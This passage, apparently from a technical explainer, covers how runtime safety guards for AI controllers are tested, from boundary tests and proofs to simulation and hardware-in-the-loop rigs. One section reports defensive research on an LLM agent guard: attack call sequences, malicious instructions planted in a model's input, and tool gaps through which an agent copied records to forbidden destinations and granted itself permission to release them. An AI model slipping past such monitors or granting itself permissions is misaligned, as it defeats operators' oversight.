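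A better reduction uses the rule to divide the distances at each speed into those at which the guard must trip and those at which it must not. The tester checks the last distance in the first group and the first distance in the second. This takes 1,904 tests for the 952 speeds with a threshold within range. The other 72 speeds need one test each, at the largest distance. These 1,976 tests, less than 0.05% of the full sweep, find all four faults.

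The reduced set of tests is equivalent to the full sweep only if the decision changes at most once as the distance grows. If the programmer replaced the formula with a stored table and one entry in the middle were corrupt, the reduced set would miss an error that the full sweep would find. Someone has to read the code to know whether the condition holds.

### Nine tests instead of 81

Covering arrays become useful when there are many inputs. Suppose a more elaborate brake guard adjusts its threshold for four conditions, each with three possible values. Testing every combination takes 3⁴ = 81 tests. The following nine cover every pair of values:

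| Test | Road | Load | Brakes | Sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dry | Empty | Cold | Camera |
| 2 | Dry | Half | Warm | Both |
| 3 | Dry | Full | Hot | Radar |
| 4 | Wet | Empty | Warm | Radar |
| 5 | Wet | Half | Hot | Camera |
| 6 | Wet | Full | Cold | Both |
| 7 | Icy | Empty | Hot | Both |
| 8 | Icy | Half | Cold | Radar |
| 9 | Icy | Full | Warm | Camera |

Any two columns contain all nine combinations of their values. The four conditions form six pairs, which gives 54 pairs of values to cover. Each test covers six of them, so at least nine tests are needed.

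If the guard computes the wrong threshold whenever a fully loaded car is on ice, test 9 catches it. If the fault also requires hot brakes, all nine tests pass, because the only test with a full load on ice has warm brakes. The nine tests include 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three values, so they would catch about a third of such faults by luck.

t-way testing covers every combination of values for any t inputs. For n inputs with v values each, the number of tests grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ·log n. Going from 4 inputs to 40 less than triples the number of tests, but raising t by one multiplies it by about v. The method therefore works well for a device with many settings if each fault depends on only a few of them.

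### From past faults to a new device

Failure records provide evidence that faults behave this way. In a NASA database that Elks and colleagues cite, 67% of failures took only one parameter to trigger, 93% took at most two, and 98% took at most three. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found a similar pattern in other software, with the cumulative share of failures approaching 100% at six parameters.

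A tutorial on combinatorial testing from SBA Research (2019), an Austrian research centre, suggests that failures usually involve few variables because most program branches test only a few. It compares the failure data with 7,685 conditions from the "if" and "while" statements of avionics software, and finds that faults in untested software seem to have a similar distribution to those conditions.

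It is less certain how far the records apply to a new guard. They include only failures that somebody noticed and described in enough detail to count the conditions involved. NIST, for example, could use only 109 of the 342 medical-device recalls it reviewed. A fault that requires seven unusual values at once could remain in a system for decades without entering any database. There is also a bias in the other direction. SBA Research points out that testing and use remove the simple faults first, so the faults left in mature software tend to involve more variables than those in new code.

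A covering array can also catch faults that involve more variables than its nominal strength, because every test contains larger combinations. In *Estimating Fault Detection Effectiveness*, Kuhn, Kacker and Lei describe a set of 5-way tests that found every fault planted in a program, including some that involved nine variables. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one program.

More seriously, the percentages are based on how many parameters each fault involves, not on which values trigger it. The brake guard has only two inputs, so no fault in its comparator can involve more than two. The 25 tests above cover every pair of the selected values, so they are a complete 2-way test, but they still miss two of the four faults. Even knowing exactly how many parameters past faults involved could not have helped the tester choose distance code 826.

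### The Idaho smart-sensor study

Carl Elks's team at Virginia Commonwealth University tried combinatorial testing on a real device for Idaho National Laboratory, with help from NIST. In a June 2019 report, they wrote that testing all 6-way combinations could find all bugs. By September they had softened the claim, saying that it could significantly reduce defects.

In *Preliminary Results of a Bounded Exhaustive Testing Study*, Elks, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) tested a "smart" pressure sensor, which has its own microcontroller and software. It contains no AI, but a guard might rely on this kind of sensor for its readings. The code had already been used for years in a drone's autopilot.

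The team tested two functions, one of which calculates pressure from raw pressure and temperature readings. The other is a Kalman filter, which reduces noise by combining each new measurement with the previous estimate. The team chose values for each input, a NIST program called ACTS generated the covering arrays, and a commercial tool called TESSY ran the tests on the microcontroller itself. Each test took about 0.4 seconds, so roughly 210,000 could run in a day. At that speed, the brake guard's full sweep would take almost three weeks, and the 1,976 boundary tests would take about 13 minutes.

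| Combinations covered | Pressure function: tests | Failed | Kalman filter: tests | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-way | 21 | 0 | 48 | 6 |
| 3-way | 76 | 0 | 316 | 40 |
| 4-way | 285 | 0 | 1,608 | 219 |
| 5-way | 870 | 0 | 7,776 | 1,921 |
| 6-way | 2,411 | 0 | – | – |

The filter has five inputs, and the testers chose six values for each, such as zero, a typical value and the largest number the format can hold. The 7,776 tests in the 5-way set therefore cover every combination of the chosen values (6⁵). But each input is a 32-bit number, so the complete input space has 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 10⁴⁸.

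All 2,186 failures came from two missing checks, one for division by zero and one for numbers too large for the format. The 48 pairwise tests had already found both, and the other 9,700 tests of the filter found no others. One of the first six failures occurred when three inputs were zero, a 3-way combination that the pairwise set happened to include.

The third defect was in the pressure function, which passed all its tests. The sensor head sends 24-bit readings, which cannot exceed 16,777,215, and the testers had included 16,777,216 expecting those tests to fail. The function accepted the invalid reading and calculated a pressure from it, and the automatic check passed the result. The testers found the defect only because the pass surprised them. Elks and colleagues think the most likely trigger in use would be a hardware fault that sends an extra byte to the function.

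The filter's oracle was weak in a similar way. In all six pairwise failures, the expected value was the same infinity or "not a number" as the actual value, and the tests failed because the comparison didn't accept such values as a match. If a mistake in the equations it shared with the oracle had made the filter return a finite but wrong number, the tests would have passed.

The report also gives 100% code coverage for every test set, including a demanding measure called modified condition/decision coverage, which checks that each condition can change a decision on its own. This result means little for the filter, which has no branches, so any single test executes all of its code.

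Elks and colleagues had prepared about 42 versions of the code with deliberate faults but had not yet run the tests on them, so the study does not show how many faults the method misses. They note that finding memory leaks and certain race conditions (errors that depend on the order in which parts of a program run) requires other methods. They also did not test the sensor's operating system. In a follow-up paper, Jayakumar, Kuhn and colleagues (2021) conclude that automated testing of this kind can exercise the combinations of inputs and states economically and systematically. An applicant would still have to persuade the NRC that the tested combinations represent all the others.

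### Proof covers the cases without listing them

In a formal proof, the inputs stay as symbols. To check the brake guard's comparator, an engineer gives the code and the rule to a solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The engineer then asks for any distance and speed at which the code and the rule disagree. For the code with the 16-bit overflow, the solver might return speed code 400 and distance code 500, where the guard should trip but doesn't. If the solver proves that no such pair exists, the code is correct for all 4,194,304 pairs.

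A solver can sometimes answer the same question for 64-bit inputs, which are too numerous for any sweep to cover. The difficulty depends more on the arithmetic than on the number of cases. Additions and comparisons are usually easy, but long chains of multiplication or floating-point operations can keep a solver running indefinitely.

Proof by induction also works for guards that remember earlier samples. For the guard that waits for three consecutive yeses, the engineer proves that the counter starts at zero, and that if it is correct after one sample, it is correct after the next. These two steps cover histories of any length. If the programmer forgot to stop the counter at three, the second step fails, which exposes the fault.

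### Proving that the C code matches the specification

Engineers at NASA write monitors in a language called Copilot, which describes a monitor as operations on streams of values, such as successive speed readings. The Copilot compiler translates this description into C code that runs on the aircraft. A mistake in the compiler could therefore introduce a fault into a monitor even if its description is correct.

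*Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Dodds and colleagues, 2023) describes CopilotVerifier, which runs alongside the compiler and generates a new proof for each monitor. The proof is a bisimulation, an induction that compares two programs step by step. It first shows that the description and the C program start in matching states, and then that from any matching states, the same inputs lead to the same outputs and to new matching states. The two therefore agree on every possible sequence of inputs. The proof also shows that the C program either cannot crash or crashes only where the description would.

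This nearly meets the NRC's definition, which requires covering every input and every sequence, but only for one of the guard's four claims, that the code implements the rule. If an engineer enters the speed in the wrong units in the Copilot description, the C code will contain the same mistake and CopilotVerifier will still verify the code. The proof applies to LLVM code, an intermediate form between C and machine instructions, so it also assumes that the last stage of compilation is correct. It doesn't cover the handwritten code that delivers sensor readings to the monitor and responds when the monitor trips.

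Engineers proved properties of the drone monitors at NASA's Langley Research Center and also ran randomized tests for memory errors and crashes. Random tests can't rule out such errors, but they run the compiled program and can catch a mistake in something the proof assumed was correct.

### Proving that the guarded system stays safe

To prove that a car will stop, engineers have to describe its motion as well as its software. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (2024), by Slagel, White and colleagues, does this for the Simplex design in general. They express the design as a hybrid program, which combines the separate steps of software with the continuous motion of a physical system, and they check the proofs in PVS, a proof assistant developed at SRI International. Engineers who fill in the framework for their own system get its safety guarantee without having to assume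 anything about what the AI controller does. The worked example is an automatic braking system for a vehicle.

A small proof of this kind is possible for the brake guard. The slack is the distance to the obstacle minus the braking distance, v²/(2a). Under full braking, the distance to the obstacle shrinks at rate v. The speed falls at rate a, so the braking distance shrinks at rate v·a/a, which is also v. The slack therefore stays constant, and the car stops that far from the obstacle. The fallback is safe as long as some slack remains when the brakes take effect.

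The proof fails at the remaining step, which is to show that some slack is always left at that moment, whatever the network does. The guard's formula assumes that the car holds its speed during the 0.3 s before the brakes take effect, but the network can accelerate during that time. Suppose the guard trips at 20 m/s and the car accelerates at 3 m/s² until the brakes engage. It travels 6.1 m and reaches 20.9 m/s, from which it needs another 36.4 m to stop. The car therefore needs 42.5 m in total, but the guard tripped 41.33 m from the obstacle, so the car uses up the whole 2 m margin and hits the obstacle at almost 4 m/s.

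No sweep would have found this, because the oracle uses the same formula as the guard. The corrected rule must include the car's maximum acceleration, which raises the threshold at 20 m/s to about 44.5 m. It must also allow for the time between sensor readings.

### What the proof takes for granted

Even with the corrected rule, the theorem applies only where its assumptions hold. The distance reading must be accurate to within the margin, so the proof does not apply if the radar misses a motorcycle. The obstacle must not be moving towards the car, the road must allow a deceleration of 6 m/s², and the total delay must stay within 0.3 s.

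The fallback also depends on the brakes working and on stopping being safe. Full braking in a car is simple enough to analyse with a line of calculus, but a group of aircraft that have to avoid each other may need a fallback that plans several moves ahead. Proving in advance that such a fallback will always succeed can be as hard as verifying the controller it backs up.

### Checking the fallback's plan at run time

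*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2022) describes a guard whose fallback controller doesn't have to be proved safe in advance. At every step, the guard gets a complete plan from the fallback controller and checks it before using it.

In a car, for example, the driving network could propose its next command ten times a second, and the fallback controller could propose a list of commands to follow it, ending with the car at a standstill. The guard uses a model of the car to calculate what would happen if the car carried out the network's command and then the whole list. If the car would stay clear of obstacles throughout and end in a state where it can safely remain, the guard allows the command and stores the list. Otherwise, it discards both proposals and carries out the next command from the list it stored earlier.

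The safety argument is again an induction. The car starts with a checked plan. At every step, it either receives a new checked plan or carries out part of the old one, so it never runs out of safe commands. The argument doesn't require either controller to be correct. If the fallback controller keeps proposing bad plans, the car brakes to a stop more often than necessary but doesn't crash.

With this design, even a second neural network can serve as the fallback, because if both networks fail at once, the stored plan from before the failure still brings the car safely to a stop. Mehmood and colleagues demonstrated the design on a group of robots and on groups of simulated F-16s, where neural networks avoided collisions even though the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands.

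The checker is now the part that has to be verified, and it is more complicated than a comparison of two numbers. It has to finish its calculation within each step, and its model has to predict the car's motion accurately or allow for the worst case. A plan of 40 commands of 8 bits each also adds 320 bits of input, too many to sweep, so engineers have to prove the checker's code correct or test a small sample of plans.

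## Tests in simulation

The proof that the brake guard stops the car assumes that the car can brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², the car needs 56 m to stop from 20 m/s, but the guard trips at 41.3 m. The code still passes every sweep because it follows the formula exactly, but the formula assumes stronger braking than this road allows.

Simulation can reveal such an error. A simulator calculates in small time steps how the car and everything around it move. The neural network drives the simulated car, and the guard reads simulated sensors. When the guard trips, the simulator applies the brakes and works out whether the car stops in time. The oracle is now whether the car collides, which doesn't depend on the guard's formula.

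A tester can map where the guard fails by varying the speed and the grip of the road. The 2 m margin makes up for the longer braking distance on the wet road only at speeds up to about 6.9 m/s (25 km/h). At 20 m/s, the guard works only if the car can brake at about 5.7 m/s² or more, so the margin covers a loss of grip of roughly 6%. The tester finds these failures only if the simulator includes wet roads. If every simulated road allows braking at 6 m/s², the guard passes every run, just as it passed the sweep.

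A simulated drive also contains the situations the network itself gets the car into. The previous section described a crash in which the network accelerates after the guard has tripped. A simulation would show whether this network ever does that. The tester can also watch what happens after the guard intervenes, which a recorded drive can't show.

### Why coverage does not carry over to a new controller

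Developers retrain driving networks often, and they would like to avoid testing the whole guarded car again each time. A simple formula seems to offer a way out:

crash rate = controller's crash rate × (1 − monitor coverage)

If the network alone would crash once in 10,000 km and the monitor averts 99% of those crashes, the formula gives one crash per million kilometres. Measuring the two factors separately takes far less driving than measuring such a low rate directly. After retraining, the developers would measure the network's crash rate again and reuse the old coverage figure.

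The formula is correct when both factors come from the same car, so keeping the old coverage is a mistake. Terrosi and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to measure how much this mistake can matter. They trained a single neural network to do everything from perception to steering and saved it at five checkpoints during training, C1 to C5. The monitor used no machine learning. It tracked objects with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, and braked based on the braking distance and the relative speed, much as the brake guard does.

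Trips began at 150 places in a simulated town, and each ran through 15 other places. The team combined these trips with four levels of traffic and four random seeds, which gave 2,400 scenarios. Each controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. The team then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor running. They logged its alerts but did not let it brake the car until two seconds before the recorded crash. If the car then avoided the collision, the team credited the monitor and ended the run.

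Simply switching the monitor on and driving again would not have worked, because an early false alarm would have slowed the car, and it might then never have met the hazard that caused the original crash.

With the lightest traffic, the results were:

| Controller | Crashes per km without monitor | Monitor coverage | Crashes per km with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
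| C3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 |
| C5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |

From C2 to C5, the network's own crash rate fell by 42%, but the car with the monitor became no safer. With twice as many vehicles on the road, it became clearly less safe. There, C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor but 18% more often with it. Averaged over the four traffic levels, crashes with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per km. A developer who combined C5's own crash rate with the coverage measured on C2 would have predicted 0.107, 39% too low.

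An invented breakdown shows how this can happen. Suppose the monitor averts 90% of collisions with cars ahead but only 20% of collisions with people who step out from the side. Over 100 km, a controller creates 40 hazards with cars and 10 with people. The monitor's coverage is 76%, and 12 crashes remain. More training cuts the hazards with cars to 15 but raises those with people to 14. The total falls from 50 to 29, but coverage drops to 56% and 12.7 crashes remain. If training had made both kinds of hazard rarer, fewer crashes would have remained, even with lower coverage. As long as the monitor handles each kind of hazard as well as before, the guarded car can crash more often only if the controller creates more hazards of at least one kind.

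The fall in coverage from 0.76 to 0.57 is almost certainly real. Each controller made 600 trips at each traffic level, and most of those trips probably ended in a crash, so the drop is too large to be due to chance. The rise in crashes is less certain. Terrosi and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and the 4% difference between C2 and C5 in the lightest traffic could easily be due to chance.

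Even the researchers' best controller crashed about once every 3.4 km, so the car was far too immature for the figures to apply to a real one. They studied one network and one monitor, and claim only that the effect exists, without estimating how common it is. Even so, they conclude that the controller and monitor should be assessed together whenever the controller changes, which is a demanding requirement.

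False alarms also could not cause crashes in this experiment, since the monitor had no control over the brakes until the last two seconds. The false alarm rates were between 0.4% and 1%. If they are shares of simulation steps, as the definition implies, the monitor gave a false alarm in one step every 10 to 25 seconds of driving. A real car that braked hard that often would soon be hit from behind.

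Some measures include the harm a guard causes. The safety gain defined in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* can be negative, with a minimum of −1. Aviation uses the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the avoidance system divided by the probability without it. If the system prevents ten near collisions and causes two others, the risk ratio reflects all twelve, while coverage reflects only the ten it prevented.

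### Checking a monitor against the simulated truth

A simulator stores the position of every pedestrian, so a tester can tell when a camera-based system has missed one. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, used these positions to test a monitor for a pedestrian detector in the CARLA simulator. Their rule required the detector to report any pedestrian within 30 m with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare and pedestrians partly hidden by street furniture.

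The detector broke the requirement in 31 of the difficult runs, with no sign of trouble in its output. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, a low sun blinded the camera for about a second and a half, and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor tripped because it had been tracking the pedestrian at close range, and the pedestrian disappeared from the detector's output without leaving the area.

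In the two runs the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The monitor's code worked as written, but its rule covered only the confidence and consistency of detections. The brake guard had the same kind of fault on the wet road. Yang and Wang propose an extra rule that the detector must never label a real pedestrian as a statue. This is easy to check in CARLA, but a monitor in a real car has no ground truth to compare against, so it would need a second sensor or other evidence to apply the rule.

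The samples are also small. The monitor caught 29 of 31 failures, which is compatible with an actual detection rate from about 79% to 99%. It raised no false alarms in the 100 ordinary runs, but Yang and Wang calculate that the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

A test loses much of this benefit when its results come from the guard being tested. *LabGuard* (2026) turns written laboratory rules into guards for robots and runs them in a simulated laboratory. The guards intervened at rates of 0.5% or less, and the paper concludes that they did not intervene needlessly. But a low rate doesn't show whether the interventions were justified, or how many hazards the guards missed. In the main test, the counts of violations came from the guards' own logs. Only a separate pouring experiment checked the outcome independently.

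In *Simulation-based Safety Assurance for an AVP System incorporating Learning-Enabled Components*, Esen and Liao (2023) put animals into a simulated car park. The car's object detector had not been trained on animals and usually failed to recognise them. A monitor compared the detector's output with separate estimates of depth and motion, detected that they disagreed, and signalled another guard to stop the car. This example shows that the mechanism can work on an unfamiliar object, but not how often it would.

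### Looking for rare failures

Ordinary simulation becomes impractically slow when failures are very rare. Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-studied case. Airliners carry a system that tracks nearby aircraft and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens. In *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025) review how engineers tested the current system, TCAS, and its successor, ACAS X. They judge each simulated encounter by whether it leads to a near mid-air collision, meaning that the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

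The encounters come from a statistical model of how aircraft fly. For ACAS X, engineers fitted this model to nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States. The model has to preserve relationships between variables, such as the tendency of aircraft to fly faster at higher altitudes. Otherwise it would generate encounters that never occur and leave out some that do.

If the probability of a near collision is p, the relative error of an estimate of p from n random runs is about 1/√(n·p). If p is one in a billion, a billion runs would produce one near collision on average, and reducing the relative error to 10% would take a hundred billion runs.

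#### Making failures common and correcting for it

Importance sampling reduces this number. The tester makes dangerous conditions more frequent in the simulation, then gives each failure a smaller weight to compensate. The weight is the real probability of the conditions divided by their probability in the simulation.

Suppose the brake guard can fail only when the road is icy and a pedestrian steps out late. Ice occurs on one drive in 1,000, a late pedestrian on one in 10,000, and the two are independent. In the simulation, the tester makes each occur on half of the drives. Both then occur together on about 250 of 1,000 drives, and suppose the car crashes on 100 of them. Each crash has the weight

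(0.001/0.5) × (0.0001/0.5) = 4 × 10⁻⁷

The estimated crash probability is 100 × 4 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000, or one in 25 million. A thousand runs were enough for a usable estimate of the probability of a crash that ordinary simulation would produce once in 25 million runs.

Choosing which conditions to make common is difficult. If the guard also fails in low sun, and the tester has left low sun as rare as it really is, a thousand runs will probably include no such crash. The estimate will then be too low, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results. The cross-entropy method, which Katz and colleagues describe, adjusts the sampling over several rounds to produce more failures, so the tester doesn't have to guess everything in advance. It still needs some failures or near-failures to learn from.

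#### Searching for the most likely failure

Engineers who want to fix a guard need examples of its failures more than they need a probability of failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for such examples and applies it to prototypes of ACAS X. A reinforcement-learning algorithm controls the simulator's random events, choosing the pilots' manoeuvres second by second to try to bring about a near collision. It loses points for unlikely manoeuvres and when the aircraft miss each other by a wide distance, so it looks for the most likely way a near collision could happen.

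The simulator contains models of the sensors, pilots and aircraft, and ACAS X was a sealed program with a hidden internal state. The search therefore controls these only indirectly, by choosing the seeds of the random number generators, as *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains. The same seeds always produce the same encounter, so the search can return to a promising one and vary what happens next.

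Lee and colleagues searched 100 encounters between two aircraft, with 2,000 iterations for each, and found a near collision in 18. In 100 encounters between three aircraft, they found one in 25. These figures are not failure rates, because the starting positions made a near collision likely and the algorithm then searched for ways to cause one.

In one simulated encounter, ACAS X told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot was then below the other aircraft and began climbing towards it, and the instruction to reverse came too late. In several three-aircraft encounters, all three pilots were told to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft drew closer without gaining any vertical separation. This happened because ACAS X coordinated the aircraft in pairs, and the pairwise messages could conflict. The developers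 already knew about this weakness.

Lee and colleagues considered other near collisions very unlikely because they required extreme flying, such as a sudden dive towards an aircraft about to pass below. Intervening earlier would prevent some of these near collisions but also produce more unnecessary alerts. When the search found no failure in an encounter, nobody can tell whether the system was safe or the search missed one.

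#### Concentrating on the boundary

Another approach is to learn where safe operation ends. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) studied a neural network that keeps an unmanned aircraft on the centre line while it taxis down a runway. The simulator runs in real time, so each test takes about three minutes, and a sweep as large as the brake guard's would take 24 years.

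Their tool fits a statistical model to the results so far, uses it to estimate the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and picks the next test near that boundary. They compared two networks and used the results to set up a guard that switches to whichever network performs better in the current conditions, or to a fallback if neither is good enough. Because the guard's design depends on these tests, any error in the simulated boundary carries over into the switching rule, and tests in the same simulator are unlikely to find it.

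### Simulating the world of an AI agent

A language-model agent acts through software tools, so its simulated world can be much simpler than a simulated road. In *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents*, Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that plans medical evacuations for a military staff. Their world model tracks routes, patient records, open communication channels and permissions. A guard between the agent and its tools tries each proposed call on a copy of the simulated world, checks the rules there, and carries out the call only if the result is acceptable.

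The guard combines three monitors. The spatial monitor checks where aircraft and records may go, the temporal monitor checks the order and timing of actions, and the text monitor checks written descriptions for warning signs. Some violations only appear when all three kinds of information are combined. In one example, the agent obtains a protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo description, and sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable by itself, but a medical aircraft may not carry ammunition across the line under that marking.

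Kekatos and colleagues wrote nine attacks and nine harmless sequences of calls. Without a guard, all nine attacks succeeded. Each monitor alone let seven through, and the best pair let three through. All three together let one through, because the text monitor only flagged it as suspicious and passed the case to a person. When the guard also refused calls flagged as suspicious, it stopped all nine attacks and refused none of the harmless sequences. A simpler guard with no memory of earlier calls missed six attacks and refused three harmless sequences.

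The guard stopped all nine attacks, but with a sample that small, the true rate of missed attacks could still be nearly 30%. The team repeated the test for an agent that plans military supplies and got identical results, but they had built the second set of attacks to mirror the first. They also generated 400 random variations for each of the two agents. The guard missed no attacks and refused no harmless sequences, which puts upper limits of 1.8% on the true rate of missed attacks and 2.0% on the true rate of wrongful refusals. Those limits apply only to variations on seven patterns the team chose, and an attacker could use others.

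The random variations had already exposed a bug that the team's own examples had missed. The guard looked up permission under the name of the destination's security domain when the agent opened a channel for sharing records, but under the partner's name when the agent sent a record directly. The handwritten attack included no permission, so both lookups correctly failed. The generated harmless cases did include permission, and the guard wrongly refused all 33. The results above come from the corrected version.

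#### The cross-check with MonPoly

The team also checked the temporal monitor against MonPoly, an existing program for checking rules about the order and timing of events. They translated the temporal rules into MonPoly's language and gave it the log of the 18 evacuation sequences. Both programs reported violations only at the same six of the log's 32 time points.

A second existing program, DejaVu, reported five of the six violations. The sixth was a missed deadline for an urgent casualty, and the plain version of DejaVu's language can't express time limits. Running DejaVu also showed that the team had put some events in the wrong place when exporting the log.

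Agreement with a separate program is good evidence that the temporal monitor's code implements its rules. But 32 time points make a very small test, and the two rules about missing launch clearances were never triggered because no attack omitted a clearance. The same people wrote both versions of the rules, so a misunderstanding could appear in both. The spatial and text monitors were not checked against a separate program. The text monitor is only a list of warning words, which an attacker could avoid by rephrasing.

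#### What happens after a refusal

An agent may try again after a refusal, so the team also let a simulated planner respond to the guard. This planner was a fixed program that chose the fastest hospital and ignored the rules on sharing records. In 400 runs without the guard, it broke the rules in 77.0% and delivered the patient's record in every run. With the guard, it never broke the rules, but it delivered the record in only 85.0% of runs. The guard intervened in 308 runs. In 248 of them, the planner found an acceptable alternative, typically after two extra calls. It gave up in the other 60 because no permitted hospital was within reach.

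In an earlier and much smaller experiment, the team used Llama 3.2, a very small language model with 3 billion parameters, as the planner and planted malicious instructions in its input. The model reached the forbidden state in 6 of 12 runs without the guard and in none of 12 with it. This shows that the guard can handle calls from a real model, but it is little evidence of how the guard would fare against a more capable one. The guard also refused an average of 4.6 calls per run without an attack, compared with 2.4 under attack.

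The most important faults were outside the rules, so tests of the rules alone would not have revealed them. Three tools could place a patient record without going through the spatial check, which let the agent copy a record straight to a forbidden destination. The team found one of these gaps when a live agent happened to act in an unexpected order. The agent could also grant itself permission to release a record and then use that permission. After fixing these faults, the team added a test that tries every tool that can place a record and checks that the guard refuses a forbidden destination. They also changed the guard to log who gave each permission. They reran all their experiments on the corrected version, but they don't claim to have found every gap.

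### How closely the simulator has to match the world

Engineers can calculate how accurate a simulator must be to test the brake guard. At 20 m/s, the guard prevents a crash only if the car decelerates at about 5.7 m/s² or more. If the simulator uses 6 m/s² and the real car achieves 5.5 m/s², an error of 8%, the simulated car stops in time but the real one hits the obstacle at more than 3 m/s. Engineers can check the car's deceleration by measuring braking distances on a track.

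A simulator that models cameras, pilots or pedestrians can contain many more such errors, and they can make a system look either safer or less safe than it is. Lee and colleagues gave their simulated aircraft perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay. Both assumptions probably make ACAS X look safer than it is. They also left out the early warnings that the system gives before it instructs a pilot, so sudden dangerous manoeuvres appear more likely in the simulation than they would be in flight. Nobody can tell from the simulation alone which effect is larger.

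Comparison with real flights provides some evidence of how accurate simulations are. Katz and colleagues report that the developers of the version of ACAS X for large aircraft flew 279 scripted encounters in two major flight tests. The results led them to update the simulation tools and revealed several performance problems in the system. A later nine-month trial with airline pilots revealed that the developers still had to change the alert logic and adjust the tracking software, which years of simulation had not shown.

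The test pilots had to stay a safe distance apart in all 279 encounters. The flights could therefore confirm the simulator's accuracy only for encounters without real danger, although its main purpose is to predict the dangerous ones. Car makers have the same difficulty when they check simulations of encounters with pedestrians.

The doctoral dissertation *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026) starts from real flights instead. One of its tools takes the log of a drone flight and searches for a simulated scene in which the drone behaves the same way. It then makes the scene more difficult, looking for unsafe flights and crashes, so each dangerous scenario begins close to a real flight. The robot maker ANYbotics adapted the tool for its four-legged robots, found weaknesses that manual tests had missed, and made it a required check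 before each software release. However, the simulation matches reality best before these changes, and there is no flight log to check the simulator's predictions against afterwards.

Training and testing in the same simulator can completely hide the gap between simulation and reality. Esen and Liao trained and tested their car-park detector on images from one simulator. The images didn't include the effects of a dirty lens or the noise of a real camera, so the results give little indication of how the detector would perform with either. Terrosi and colleagues simplified their simulated lidar because simulating it accurately took too much computing power.

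Simulators also often simplify time. In one experiment, the CARLA simulator advanced in fixed steps of a tenth of a second. If a simulator waits at each step for the monitor to finish its calculation, a monitor that takes half a second appears to respond at once, so the real delay has to be measured on the real hardware.

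## Tests with real hardware in the loop

The brake guard's formula allows 0.3 s between an obstacle coming into range and the brakes taking effect. Sweeps, proofs and most simulations use that figure without checking it. In the earlier example, the true delay is 0.5 s, so a car at 20 m/s travels 4 m too far, 2 m more than the margin covers, and crashes.

The same delay does no damage at low speed. At 10 m/s (36 km/h) it uses up the 2 m margin, and the car stops with its bumper touching the obstacle. At 30 m/s the car needs 4 m more than it has to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. A tester who never drives faster than 10 m/s would therefore pass a guard that is dangerously late on a main road.

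A hardware-in-the-loop test can measure the part of this delay that comes from the electronics. The guard runs on the real computer, while a simulator supplies everything around it in real time.

### What becomes real at each step

Engineers usually work up to such a test by replacing one simulated part at a time. The car and the road stay simulated throughout.

| Step | What runs | Where it runs | Faults that can now appear |
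|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the loop | A design model of the guard | Desktop computer | Mistakes in the logic |
| Software in the loop | The guard's source code | Desktop computer | Coding errors |
| Processor in the loop | The same code, compiled for the target | Target processor, often on a development board | Number formats, execution time |
| Hardware in the loop | The complete control unit | Its own processor, connectors and data lines | Message delays, lost signals, failed handovers |

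Timings from the first two steps are weak evidence of how fast the finished product will run. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) reports that a guard for cruise control took about 2 ms per step on a desktop processor, and notes that the figure is specific to that computer.

Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems*, took an emergency-braking system partway through these steps. They put their monitors on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. At first they simulated the car, its sensors and the braking controller in Simulink, a modelling program, which sent signals to the FPGA as the simulation ran. They then moved the controller to a real microcontroller but kept the car and sensors in Simulink because they had no car.

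In this second set-up, the FPGA read the controller's internal values through a debugging port and checked that the collision warning was on whenever the controller was braking. The team reports four pairs of values, and the monitor flagged the one that broke the rule. This is evidence that values travel correctly from the microcontroller to the monitor, but of little else. The paper gives the share of the chip that one rule occupies (under 2%) but no response times. The team also had to add instructions to the controller's code to get the values out. Those instructions take time to run, so timings measured with them apply only to a product that keeps them.

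*A Development Platform to Evaluate UAV Runtime Verification Through Hardware-in-the-loop Simulation* (Rafeeq, 2020), from Virginia Tech, describes a platform that connects a simulated drone to autopilot software on a real flight controller and to monitors on reconfigurable hardware. The tester can make the simulated drone break a rule and check whether the monitor starts the corrective action, without risking an aircraft. Several monitors can run in parallel without taking processing time from the autopilot, because they have their own hardware. *Enhancing Trust in Autonomous Systems without Verifying Software*, an earlier thesis from the same university, describes monitors on an off-the-shelf drone and tests that triggered an override for every rule. According to the thesis, the monitors are only as good as the sensor data and the completeness of the rules, which a better test bench would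 not improve.

### Faults that appear only on the hardware

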